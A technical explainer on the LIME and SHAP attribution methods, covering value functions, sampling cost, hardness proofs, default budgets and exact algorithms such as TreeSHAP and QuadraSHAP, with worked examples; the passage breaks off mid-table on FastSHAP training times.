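# Limits of LIME and SHAP on high-dimensional and temporal inputs: computing cost and unstable explanations

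## What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Each method takes one input and returns a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, showing how far that part pushed the model's output up or down. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can use the list to judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds.

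In their general form, LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box, using only its outputs on chosen inputs. One way to measure what a part of an input contributed is to remove it, run the model again and compare the outputs. Because parts often work together, a careful measurement also has to consider removing them in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Three parts have 8 combinations, twenty have more than a million, and an hour of readings from a single sensor, one per minute, has about 10¹⁸. On inputs of that size, both methods usually run the model on a random sample of the combinations. Running the sample takes time, and a second sample can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

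### Taking features away

A *feature* is one unit of the input that receives a score, such as a column of a table, a region of an image, a word, or one variable at one time step. A feature's score for one prediction is its *attribution*. A *mask* is a list of d zeros and ones, where d is the number of features, with a 1 for each feature that keeps its value and a 0 for each feature that gets a replacement. The features that a mask keeps form a *coalition*, a term from game theory. With three features, the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps the coalition {1, 3}.

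Something has to fill the gaps, because most models cannot run on an input with missing values. The *background data* supply the replacements. The *value function* v(S) is the rule that gives the model's output when the input keeps only the features in coalition S. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, discuss three common rules. The simplest inserts a fixed baseline, such as zeros. A second rule fills the gaps from many rows of the training data in turn and averages the outputs:

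v(S) = average, over background rows b, of f(features in S from x, all other features from b)

where f is the model and x the input under explanation. The conditional rule also averages, but it draws the replacements from the values that tend to occur alongside the features kept.

The choice matters most when features depend on one another. If a bank's model uses age and years in employment, filling gaps from random rows can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of work, an input unlike anything in the training data. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs but requires estimating how the features vary together, which Lin and colleagues describe as more complex and more error-prone. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then assumed independent features so that they could use the simpler average.

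*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Researchers disagree about which to prefer. According to the survey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional average confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the simpler average tests the model at points that never occur in real data.

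### The LIME procedure

LIME approximates the model near one input with a *surrogate*, a simple, usually linear model whose coefficients a person can read. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the features. For an image, the software cuts the picture into patches of similar colour. For a text, each distinct word is one feature, and removing it removes every occurrence. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how LIME turns a numeric column into ranges, so that the score belongs to a statement such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8" and not to the column as a whole.
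2. Sample masked inputs. Draw m random masks, build the matching inputs and run the model on each one; m is the *sampling budget*. For images the default is 1,000 masks that keep each region with probability one half, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, report. The text version draws the number of words to delete first and then the words themselves, with a default of 5,000 samples, according to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*.
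3. Weight the samples by closeness. A masked input z gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²), where D(z) is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. Inputs that have lost many features count for less.
4. Fit the surrogate. Find the intercept β₀ and the slopes β₁, …, β_d that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)²

where the sum runs over the m samples, f(z) is the model's output on the masked input and z₁, …, z_d are the zeros and ones of its mask. The slope β_j is the attribution of feature j.

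LIME software adds a penalty to this objective. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the explanation to K features. They selected these with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small slopes to zero, and then fitted the slopes by least squares. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default for images as ridge regression, which discourages large slopes. They leave the ridge penalty out of their analysis because it is very light with 1,000 samples and about 100 regions.

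### Shapley values and the SHAP family

SHAP starts from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the joint winnings of a group of players. Here the features are the players and v(S) is what a coalition wins. Start with every feature removed and put the features back one at a time, in some order. Each feature changes the output by some amount as it enters. The *Shapley value* of feature i is its average change over all d! possible orders. Collecting the orders in which the same coalition S comes before feature i gives the usual formula:

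φᵢ = Σ s!(d − s − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i.

Within any one order the changes add up to the whole distance from the empty coalition to the full one, so their averages do too:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = v(all features) − v(no features)

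The attributions therefore sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. This property is called additivity, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition. The proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't settle whether to use zeros, averages or conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential in the calculation.

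SHAP is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature and its average. TreeSHAP computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees, and Deep SHAP passes approximate contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network. For an arbitrary model, a user can average each feature's contribution over randomly drawn feature orders, or use KernelSHAP, which recovers Shapley values from a weighted regression much like LIME's. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may have used different estimators and different value functions.

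### Three features by hand

The model f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ outputs 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). Removed features take the baseline value 0. Feature 1 affects the output independently of the others, while features 2 and 3 affect it only when both are present. Three features form only eight coalitions, so all of them can be evaluated without sampling.

| Coalition S | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
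| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Feature 1 adds 2 to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is 2. Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition (weight 1/3) or to {1} (weight 1/6), but it adds 1 to {3} (weight 1/6) and 1 to {1, 3} (weight 1/3), so its value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. Feature 3 is interchangeable with feature 2, so its value is also 0.5. The three values sum to 3, which is the prediction minus the baseline output of 0.

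When LIME fits its surrogate to the same table with a very narrow kernel, masks that remove two or three features carry almost no weight compared with those that remove one. The other four masks therefore effectively determine the surrogate's intercept and three slopes. The model outputs 3 for the complete input, 1 without feature 1, 2 without feature 2 and 2 without feature 3. The slopes equal the drops in output from removing each feature, which are 2, 1 and 1. They sum to 4, which is more than the prediction of 3, so the surrogate's intercept is −1, although the model's output at the baseline is 0.

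Both calculations are correct and free of sampling error. The slope of 1 for feature 2 is the drop in output when only that feature is removed. The Shapley value of 0.5 is the feature's share when the prediction is divided among all three features. Features 2 and 3 are both needed for the same unit of output, so they split it. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places such differences in a common framework, treating explanation methods as local linear fits that differ in how they perturb the input and how they measure error. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, is one of these methods. Lin and colleagues argue that LIME becomes occlusion when its kernel is narrow enough; they checked this numerically but did not prove it.

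The narrow kernel is an extreme case. With the default width for images (σ² = 0.25) and all eight masks, the slopes in this example are about 2.05, 0.69 and 0.69, so the interaction between features 2 and 3 slightly affects the score of feature 1. A very wide kernel weights every mask equally and gives 2, 0.5 and 0.5. These are Banzhaf values, which are averages that weight every coalition equally. Lin and colleagues found that LIME's default settings give values very close to these with 10 to 25 features.

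LIME's scores match the Shapley values here only because no more than two features interact. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated that when an image model responds only if p regions are all present, LIME with a wide kernel gives each region a slope of roughly 1/2^(p−1). For five regions, that is 1/16 each, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5. LIME's five scores therefore add up to less than a third of the output that the regions jointly produce.

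The choice of background data can change the explanation just as much. If the model and the input stay the same but the baseline value of feature 2 is 1 instead of 0, removing feature 2 no longer changes the output. The Shapley values become 2, 0 and 1, which still sum to 3. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the model x₁x₂, where the credit for the product depends on the reference input the analyst picks.

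### Three meanings of "unstable"

Critics often call LIME and SHAP unstable, but the term can refer to several different problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues, defines LIME's stability issue broadly enough to include repeated runs, small changes to the input, and changes to the sampling or the model. These problems are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

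*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between explanations of the same input by the same method with the same settings, and random sampling alone causes it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top reasons for a refused loan, while a rerun on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. A larger sampling budget generally reduces this variation, and a calculation that uses every coalition and a fixed background, like the one above, has none.

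*Input sensitivity* is the change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that neighbouring inputs can have completely different LIME coefficients, a result that *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists among the method's limitations. Taking more samples will not necessarily remove these differences. Some of them are correct, because a faithful explanation has to differ between two neighbouring inputs if the model behaves differently at them.

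*Setting dependence* is the change in an explanation when the user changes a setting, such as the background data, the kernel width or the method of dividing an image into regions. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one document against the kernel width. The score was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

A change in the background data can be either run-to-run variation or a change in what SHAP estimates. If the settings prescribe 100 rows drawn at random from the training set, a fresh draw is run-to-run variation. Replacing the random rows with a few cluster averages changes the value function, and Hwang and colleagues point out that SHAP then estimates a different quantity, however closely the reruns agree.

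## How computing cost grows with the number of features

Most of the time that LIME or KernelSHAP spends on an explanation goes into running the model. The total is roughly a product of four numbers:

total time ≈ N · m · b · t

Here N is the number of predictions to explain, m is the sampling budget, b is the number of background rows used to fill the gaps in each masked input, and t is the time the model needs for one input. LIME and SHAP with a fixed baseline fill the gaps once per mask, so b is 1. When SHAP averages over background data, it runs the model once for each background row for every mask.

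KernelSHAP uses 2,108 masks by default for a model with 30 features. With 100 background rows, one explanation requires 210,800 model runs. At one millisecond per run, that takes three and a half minutes, and explaining predictions for a thousand customers takes about two and a half days.

The analyst sets N and b, and neither has to change when the input gains features. The budget m must grow to keep the same number of masks per feature. The model's running time t often grows too, because the model has more input to process. Fitting the regression adds a smaller amount of computation. For a linear surrogate, this grows roughly with d²·m, which hardly matters for 30 features but comes to about 2 × 10¹² arithmetic steps for 10,000 features and 22,000 masks.

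### The exact calculation

Without sampling, m is 2^d. At one millisecond per evaluation and with a single fixed baseline, 20 features take about 17 minutes, 40 features about 35 years, and 60 features about 36 million years. The hour of one-per-minute sensor readings in the previous section has 60 features. With 100 background rows instead of a single baseline, 20 features take about 29 hours. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more features in the same time.

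Graphics processors can compute exact SHAP values quickly when there are few features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed the SHAP library's exact method, which evaluates every coalition, on small neural networks for tabular data. They used an Nvidia L40S card with 48 GB of memory and 100 background rows. The largest case that finished had about a million coalitions and took a median of 9 seconds. On tables with more features, the method ran out of memory before running time became a problem. Storing every masked row at once, at four bytes per number, would take about 8 GB for 20 features and more than 300 GB for 25.

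### What the hardness proofs cover

A sum with 2^d terms can sometimes be computed without adding every term, as with the previous section's formula for linear models with independent features. Complexity theorists study which other models allow this in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as d³, rather than like 2^d.

Many of the negative results use the term *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P hard"). #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many of the 2^d possible applications with d yes/no features a given model approves. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which is the task in the better-known NP problems,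 because a solution exists whenever the count is above zero.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, show how exact attributions would solve such a counting problem. Suppose that all features are yes/no, that the model M returns 1 or 0, and that every possible input is equally likely as background. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, and the average output is the share of inputs that the model approves. Rearranging gives

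number of approved inputs = 2^d · (M(x) − φ₁ − … − φ_d)

Suppose a model approves only when both of its two features are "yes", and all four possible inputs are equally likely. The Shapley values of the input (yes, yes) are then 3/8 each, which sum to 3/4. Subtracting this sum from the model's output of 1 and multiplying by the number of possible inputs gives 4 · (1 − 3/4) = 1, the number of approved inputs. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values for arbitrary models of this kind would therefore count their approved inputs just as quickly.

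Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that the link runs both ways when features are independent: exact SHAP values are as hard to compute as the model's expected output, and no harder. One direction follows from additivity, as above. For the other, take yes/no features and an input where every answer is "yes". To score one feature, the Shapley formula needs the value function summed over all coalitions of each size k drawn from the n other features. There are 2ⁿ coalitions but only n + 1 of these sums, v₀ to vₙ. Now choose a number z above 0, raise each feature's probability p of a "yes" to (p + z)/(1 + z), and compute the model's expected output E_z under the new probabilities. The sums satisfy

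v₀ + z·v₁ + z²·v₂ + … + zⁿ·vₙ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z

Repeating this with n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which are enough to solve for all the sums. Running this procedure once with the scored feature fixed at "yes" and once with it fixed at "no" gives all the values used in the Shapley formula.

When features are independent, exact SHAP values are tractable for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid activations and even for logistic regression. The logistic regression result applies to explanations of the predicted probability. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids the problem, because they are a linear function of the features.

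Arenas and colleagues showed that, for models written as logic circuits, exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time if the branches of every AND share no features and the branches of every OR can never be true together. Decision trees fit this description. They also showed that dropping either condition makes the problem #P-hard.

Computing cost depends as much on the value function as on the model. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that computing exact values is #P-hard when the conditional average is taken over the rows of a dataset, even for a model that outputs one of its features. With the simpler average, called interventional, the same background data do not cause this hardness. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared the variants across models in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* and noted that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute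 the interventional one. The table combines their results with the earlier ones, for background data made up of actual rows.

| Model | Fixed baseline | Simple average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that output a number | polynomial | polynomial | intractable |
| Tree ensembles that output only a class | intractable | intractable | intractable |
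| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | intractable | intractable | intractable |

The first two rows mean that a boosted-tree model's numerical score is easy to explain exactly, but its final yes-or-no decision can be hard to. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) also analyses regression and classification separately for additive models, and finds that the distinction matters only for SHAP among the kinds of explanation it studies.

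Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is hard even with a fixed baseline, but restricting the network can make it easier. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Exact SHAP values for these networks can be computed in polynomial time if the width is fixed, but the problem stays hard if only the depth is fixed.

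### Why good estimates remain possible

These theorems are about worst cases. No known method is fast on every model in a #P-hard class, but one may be fast on a particular trained network. Boetius and colleagues computed exact values on tables with up to 25 features by bounding the network's output over whole groups of coalitions at once. They did the same in 34 seconds for an image of a digit cut into 64 regions, which has more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, but the output was constant across many of them. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the method produced neither exact values nor tight bounds.

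The theorems also mostly concern exact values, which analysts rarely need. A Shapley value is an average over feature orders, so it can be estimated from a random sample of them. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, a feature's contribution in any one order lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of such averages, then implies that about 3,000 random orders put a feature's estimate within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability. The number of orders needed is the same for 20 features as for 20,000. Each order gives one contribution for every feature and takes d + 1 model runs with a fixed baseline, so the number of model runs grows in proportion to d.

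An error of 0.05 can still be too large. If a thousand features share an output of 1 and all push it up, the average attribution is 0.001, and the error is 50 times larger. A guarantee on the *relative* error, the error as a fraction of the true value, would help, but it is harder to obtain. Arenas and colleagues considered rules of the form "approve if (A and B) or (C and D) or …". Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can meet every relative error a user might ask for, even if each bracket holds at most two features and none of them is negated. No such method can reliably decide which of two features has the higher score, either. Sampling can separate features whose scores are far apart, so the difficulty is with features that are nearly tied.

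In practice, estimators do well with a tiny fraction of the coalitions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven estimators with about 100 coalitions per feature. On one dataset with 60 features, they used 5,521 of roughly 10¹⁸ coalitions. The mean squared error was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for plain sampling of feature orders and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the paper's own method, so the choice of estimator can greatly affect accuracy for the same number of coalitions.

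### Default budgets

Few users calculate how many masks they need from error bounds, and many keep the software's default. According to the SHAP library's documentation, KernelSHAP's automatic setting is 2d + 2,048 masks per prediction, where d is the number of features. RAPIDS uses the same formula in its version for graphics processors. So does Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, whose documentation encourages users to experiment with the number to balance accuracy against run time. The R package *kernelshap* instead computes exact values by default for up to 8 features and mixes exact calculation with sampling beyond that.

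LIME's defaults, as the previous section reported, are 1,000 masks for images and 5,000 for texts, however many regions or words there are.

| Features | KernelSHAP budget | KernelSHAP masks per feature | LIME masks per feature, images | LIME masks per feature, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,088 | 104 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 2,248 | 22 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4,048 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 22,048 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

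Up to 11 features, KernelSHAP's default number of samples exceeds the number of coalitions, so sampling is unnecessary. At 12 features the default covers about half of the coalitions, and at 20 about 0.2%. This decline is inevitable, but the drop in masks per feature is more worrying, because a regression with d slopes needs at least about d observations to determine them, and considerably more to do so well. From 20 to 1,000 features, the default number of samples roughly doubles while the number of unknowns grows fiftyfold.

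Keeping 100 masks per feature at 1,000 features would require 100,000 masks. With 100 background rows and one millisecond per model run, one explanation would then take about 2.8 hours, compared with just under seven minutes at the default. The default formula limits the computing time for wide inputs by using fewer masks per feature.

### Measured run times

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024), a business research paper, gives the most detailed account of how much computing these explanations require in a research project. Wang and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME recover known relationships in 81 simulated datasets with 10, 20 or 30 features. They trained 22 models per dataset and explained 100 test cases for each model, along with six altered copies of every case, for a total of about 1.25 million explanations per method. They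 used a server with 80 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, running up to 30 processes at a time.

One SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds for the first group of models, all boosted trees, and about 90 seconds for the second, a mix of model types. One LIME explanation took about 0.1 second. SHAP took 27.6 of the project's 35.6 days of computing, and LIME took about an hour. The SHAP explanations ran on 30 parallel processes, and a single process would have needed more than two years. Wang and colleagues say they explained a fixed sample of cases instead of whole test sets because of this computing time.

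The long SHAP times probably come mainly from the background data, since these inputs had too few features for their number to be the main cause. The study used 500 background rows and does not name the SHAP algorithm. If it was KernelSHAP with the default budget, a model with 20 features needed 2,088 × 500, or about a million, model runs per explanation. LIME needed 1,000 at the study's baseline setting. This thousandfold difference would account for most of the measured gap of 300 to 900 times in running time. For the boosted trees, TreeSHAP would have avoided the sampling.

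Using fewer background rows may therefore save a good deal of time. Wang and colleagues raised the number from 500 to 2,000 and found no significant change in how well SHAP matched the known relationships. But they averaged over many cases, so their result doesn't show that any single explanation stayed the same.

Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a graphics card for three tables with 21 to 25 features, using the largest number of samples that fitted in memory. A hundred runs took between 123 and 351 seconds, or roughly 1 to 4 seconds per run. On two of the three tables, this was longer than computing the exact values with their own method. They repeated the runs because a single estimate gives no indication of its variance. For an analyst who wants to see this variation, the number of repeats becomes a fifth factor in the product that gives the computing time.

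| Method | Features | Settings | Hardware | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Wang and colleagues) | 10–30 | 500 background rows | 80-core server | 30–90 s |
| LIME (Wang and colleagues) | 10–30 | 1,000 samples | 80-core server | 0.1 s |
| SHAP library, exact (Boetius and colleagues) | 20 | 100 background rows | L40S graphics card | 9 s |
| KernelSHAP (Boetius and colleagues) | 21–25 | largest budget that fitted in memory | L40S graphics card | about 1–4 s |

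The rows come from different models and machines, so they don't rank the methods. LIME's 0.1 second is the time for a chosen budget of 1,000 samples and doesn't show whether that was enough. LIME runs the model m times, fits a regression and stops without checking whether the scores have settled.

If an analyst divides a picture into 100 regions and then into 1,000, LIME uses 1,000 model runs by default for each explanation, so both take nearly the same time. With 1,000 regions, however, the surrogate has 1,001 unknowns and only 1,000 observations, so ordinary least squares would have no unique solution. LIME's regression still produces one because its ridge penalty penalizes large slopes, and the software returns a score for all 1,000 regions. Keeping the ten masks per region used in the first explanation would take ten times as long.

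Wang and colleagues raised LIME's sample count to 10,000 and greatly widened its kernel at the same time. LIME's ranking of the features then agreed significantly better with the benchmark ranking, but its agreement on the direction of effects fell. Because both settings changed together, the test doesn't show how much of either change came from the extra samples. It does suggest that LIME can produce better explanations than the 0.1-second ones. At the same speed per sample, a LIME explanation with a million model runs would take about 100 seconds, slightly longer than the slower of the two SHAP averages.

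## Exact algorithms and trained explainers that avoid sampling

For models with a suitable structure, such as linear models and tree ensembles, an algorithm can compute Shapley values exactly without sampling or listing the coalitions. For other models, an analyst can train a neural network to predict the attributions, and each new explanation then takes a single pass through that network. With a fixed model and fixed background data, both approaches give the same attributions on every run.

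### Linear models

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. When removed features take their average values, adding a feature to a coalition changes only that feature's own term in the model's sum. The feature therefore contributes the same amount in every order, so there is no need to average over orders.

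If a credit model adds 3 points for each year of employment and the average applicant has 8 years, an applicant with 12 years gets an attribution of 3 × (12 − 8) = 12 points for employment. A model of this form with 10,000 features needs 10,000 such multiplications.

The formula requires independent features only if the value function uses the conditional average. In that case, keeping one correlated feature also changes the expected values of the others, so a feature's contribution varies between coalitions.

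### How TreeSHAP follows coalitions down a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a value function that follows the input's branch when a test uses a kept feature. When a test uses a removed feature, the function follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values, so an algorithm can treat each tree in an ensemble separately.

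One of the paper's examples is a tree that outputs a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the training rows in each of its four leaves. For a patient with both symptoms, removing either one puts half the weight on a leaf that outputs 0. The value function is therefore 20 with no features, 40 with either symptom alone and 80 with both. Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Cough has the same value by symmetry.

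Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution, so a leaf at depth 10 involves at most 10 features, even if the table has 2,000 columns.

Evaluating every coalition separately takes a number of steps proportional to T·L·2^d, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, and d the number of features. TreeSHAP instead goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of coalitions that reach each branch. It keeps a separate total for each coalition size because Shapley weights depend on size. At each leaf, it removes each feature on the path from these totals in turn to find that feature's contribution. If D is the maximum tree depth, a path has up to D features, and removing each one means updating about D totals. Each leaf therefore takes about D² steps, and the whole calculation takes a number of steps proportional to T·L·D².

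For 1,000 trees of depth 10, each with up to 1,024 leaves, that is about 10⁸ steps. With 100 features, the direct calculation would need about 10³⁶ steps. Lundberg and colleagues reported 0.08 seconds per explanation for a model of this size.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compared TreeSHAP with sampling on a kidney disease dataset with 333 features. They estimated that getting low-variance results by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for attributions to individual features and more than three years for scores for pairs of features. TreeSHAP's attributions had no sampling variation.

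*Linear TreeShap* (2022) made TreeSHAP faster by reducing the depth factor in its running time from D² to D, where D is tree depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes that algorithm as numerically unstable and reports that the original TreeSHAP accumulates rounding errors in very deep trees. On images with 784 features, the original's attributions stopped adding up to the correct total once the trees were deeper than 32 levels. Rerunning the calculation would not reveal such errors, because they are the same each time. The paper's replacement algorithm avoids them and took 0.8 seconds instead of 8.3 to explain 1,000 images with an ensemble of 1,000 deep trees. XGBoost, a widely used tree-ensemble library, has adopted the CPU version of this algorithm.

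### Exact values for which value function?

TreeSHAP's weighting by training rows produces neither the simple average nor the true conditional average. Wettenstein and colleagues call this the most widely used version, but note that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

Suppose 40 of 100 training patients have both fever and cough, 40 have neither, and 10 have each symptom alone. One tree splits on fever first and another on cough first, but both output 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. In the fever-first tree, half of the training patients follow the fever branch, and 80% of those then follow the cough branch. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP gives fever 36 points and cough 12 in this tree. In the cough-first tree, it gives fever 12 and cough 36, although the two trees always make the same prediction. The simple average and the true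 conditional average would both give 24 points to each symptom.

An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing TreeSHAP's option to take a simple average over background rows. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP (2022)* explains how this version also avoids the exponential sum. However, its computation time grows with the number of background rows.

Other value functions can require far more computation. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models (2021)* proposes a different estimate of the conditional average, and the worst-case computation for it grows with 2^D. That factor is 1,024 at depth 10, where D² is 100, and about a billion at depth 30, where D² is 900.

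Some analysts train a tree ensemble to imitate another kind of model and then apply TreeSHAP to the imitation. The values are exact for the imitation, but they describe the original model only as well as the imitation matches it.

### QuadraSHAP and models that multiply

In the first fever example, keeping either symptom doubles the value function, from 20 to 40 or from 40 to 80. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, start from value functions of this kind, in which each kept feature j multiplies the output by a factor uⱼ:

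v(S) = c · (product of uⱼ over the features j in S)

Here c is the value with no features. The Shapley value of feature i is then a single integral:

φᵢ = c · (uᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ [product over all j ≠ i of (1 − t + t·uⱼ)] dt

To see why, suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. Sorting the features by arrival time gives the random order that the definition of the Shapley value requires. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature j has already arrived with probability t, so on average it multiplies the output by 1 − t + t·uⱼ. The arrivals are independent, so the average of the product is the product of these averages. The integral then averages over feature i's arrival time.

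The expression inside the integral multiplies d − 1 terms that are each linear in t, so it is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method, integrates such a polynomial by evaluating it at m points, called nodes, and taking a weighted sum. The method chooses both the position and the weight of each node, which makes the sum exact for every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. Therefore d/2 nodes, rounded up, are enough. In the fever example, d is 2, so one node at t = 1/2 suffices. The factor there is 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 · 2 = 1.5, and 20 · (2 − 1) · 1.5 gives the correct value of 30.

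Computing exact values for one product over 1,000 features takes 500 nodes and roughly half a million factor evaluations. The method also covers weighted sums of products, which include tree ensembles, some kernel machines (models that compare an input with stored training examples) and several kinds of regression. For these models, it can use either a fixed baseline or the simple average over background rows.

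Often far fewer nodes are enough. QuadraSHAP first calculates from the factors how many nodes will keep the integration error below a chosen tolerance. Mohammadi and colleagues compared it with PKeX-Shapley, an earlier exact algorithm for kernel machines, on the same processor. With a tolerance of one millionth, QuadraSHAP needed five or six nodes.

| Features | PKeX-Shapley, exact | QuadraSHAP, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
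|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 s | 0.002 s |
| 500 | 17.5 s | 0.04 s |
| 1,000 | 79.4 s | 0.06 s |
| 2,000 | no result within 300 s | 0.12 s |
| 5,000 | no result within 300 s | 0.30 s |

Even exact quadrature becomes slow with hundreds of thousands of features, because the computation grows with the square of the number of features. For a survival model with 396,065 features and 30 background patients, using all 198,033 nodes took 311 seconds per explanation on a graphics card. With the tolerance set to one millionth, the calculation used 41 to 53 nodes and took 0.36 seconds, and no attribution differed from the full calculation by more than 1.75 × 10⁻⁷. These times exclude building the quadrature rule.

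The method applies only to outputs with a product form, which ordinary neural networks generally lack. For logistic regression, it explains the odds of the outcome, because computing exact attributions of the probability is #P-hard (see the previous section). An increase in probability from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the odds from 9 to 99, so explanations of the two can look quite different.

### Training a network to explain

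Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained neural networks to output Shapley values directly. Computing exact values for thousands of training examples would be too slow, so they used an objective that does not need them. The network minimises the average of

(v(S) − v(no features) − sum of φᵢ(x) over the features i in S)²

over many inputs x, output classes and coalitions S, where φᵢ(x) is the network's predicted attribution for feature i and v is the value function for that input and class. The coalitions follow KernelSHAP's weights, which favour very small and very large ones.

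KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for every input, whereas FastSHAP trains one network to solve it across the whole training set, so what the network learns from one input can help it explain similar ones. Each training step draws some inputs and coalitions, predicts the attributions, measures the squared error and adjusts the network. For tabular data, the procedure also shifts all of an input's attributions by the same amount so that they add up to v(all features) − v(no features). The objective works with any value function, but a new value function requires retraining.

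The squared error does not fall to zero even when the attributions are correct. In the first section's example, features 2 and 3 each had a Shapley value of 0.5 but affected the output only together. For the coalition {2}, the correct attribution leaves a squared error of 0.25. An analyst therefore can't judge from a low training error alone how far the attributions are from the true values.

Jethani and colleagues measured how far FastSHAP's explanations were from those of KernelSHAP runs long enough to converge, using three tabular datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method they tested needed 200 to 500. KernelSHAP's default budget for these datasets is 2,072 to 2,240 masks, so FastSHAP's advantage over a default run was speed, with accuracy about the same or slightly lower.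 Sampling methods have improved since 2021, as the 2026 tests by Fumagalli and colleagues showed.

The advantage was larger for images. The next table shows times for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with each image divided into 196 regions.

| Task | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training for FastSHAP | 694 min | 146 min |
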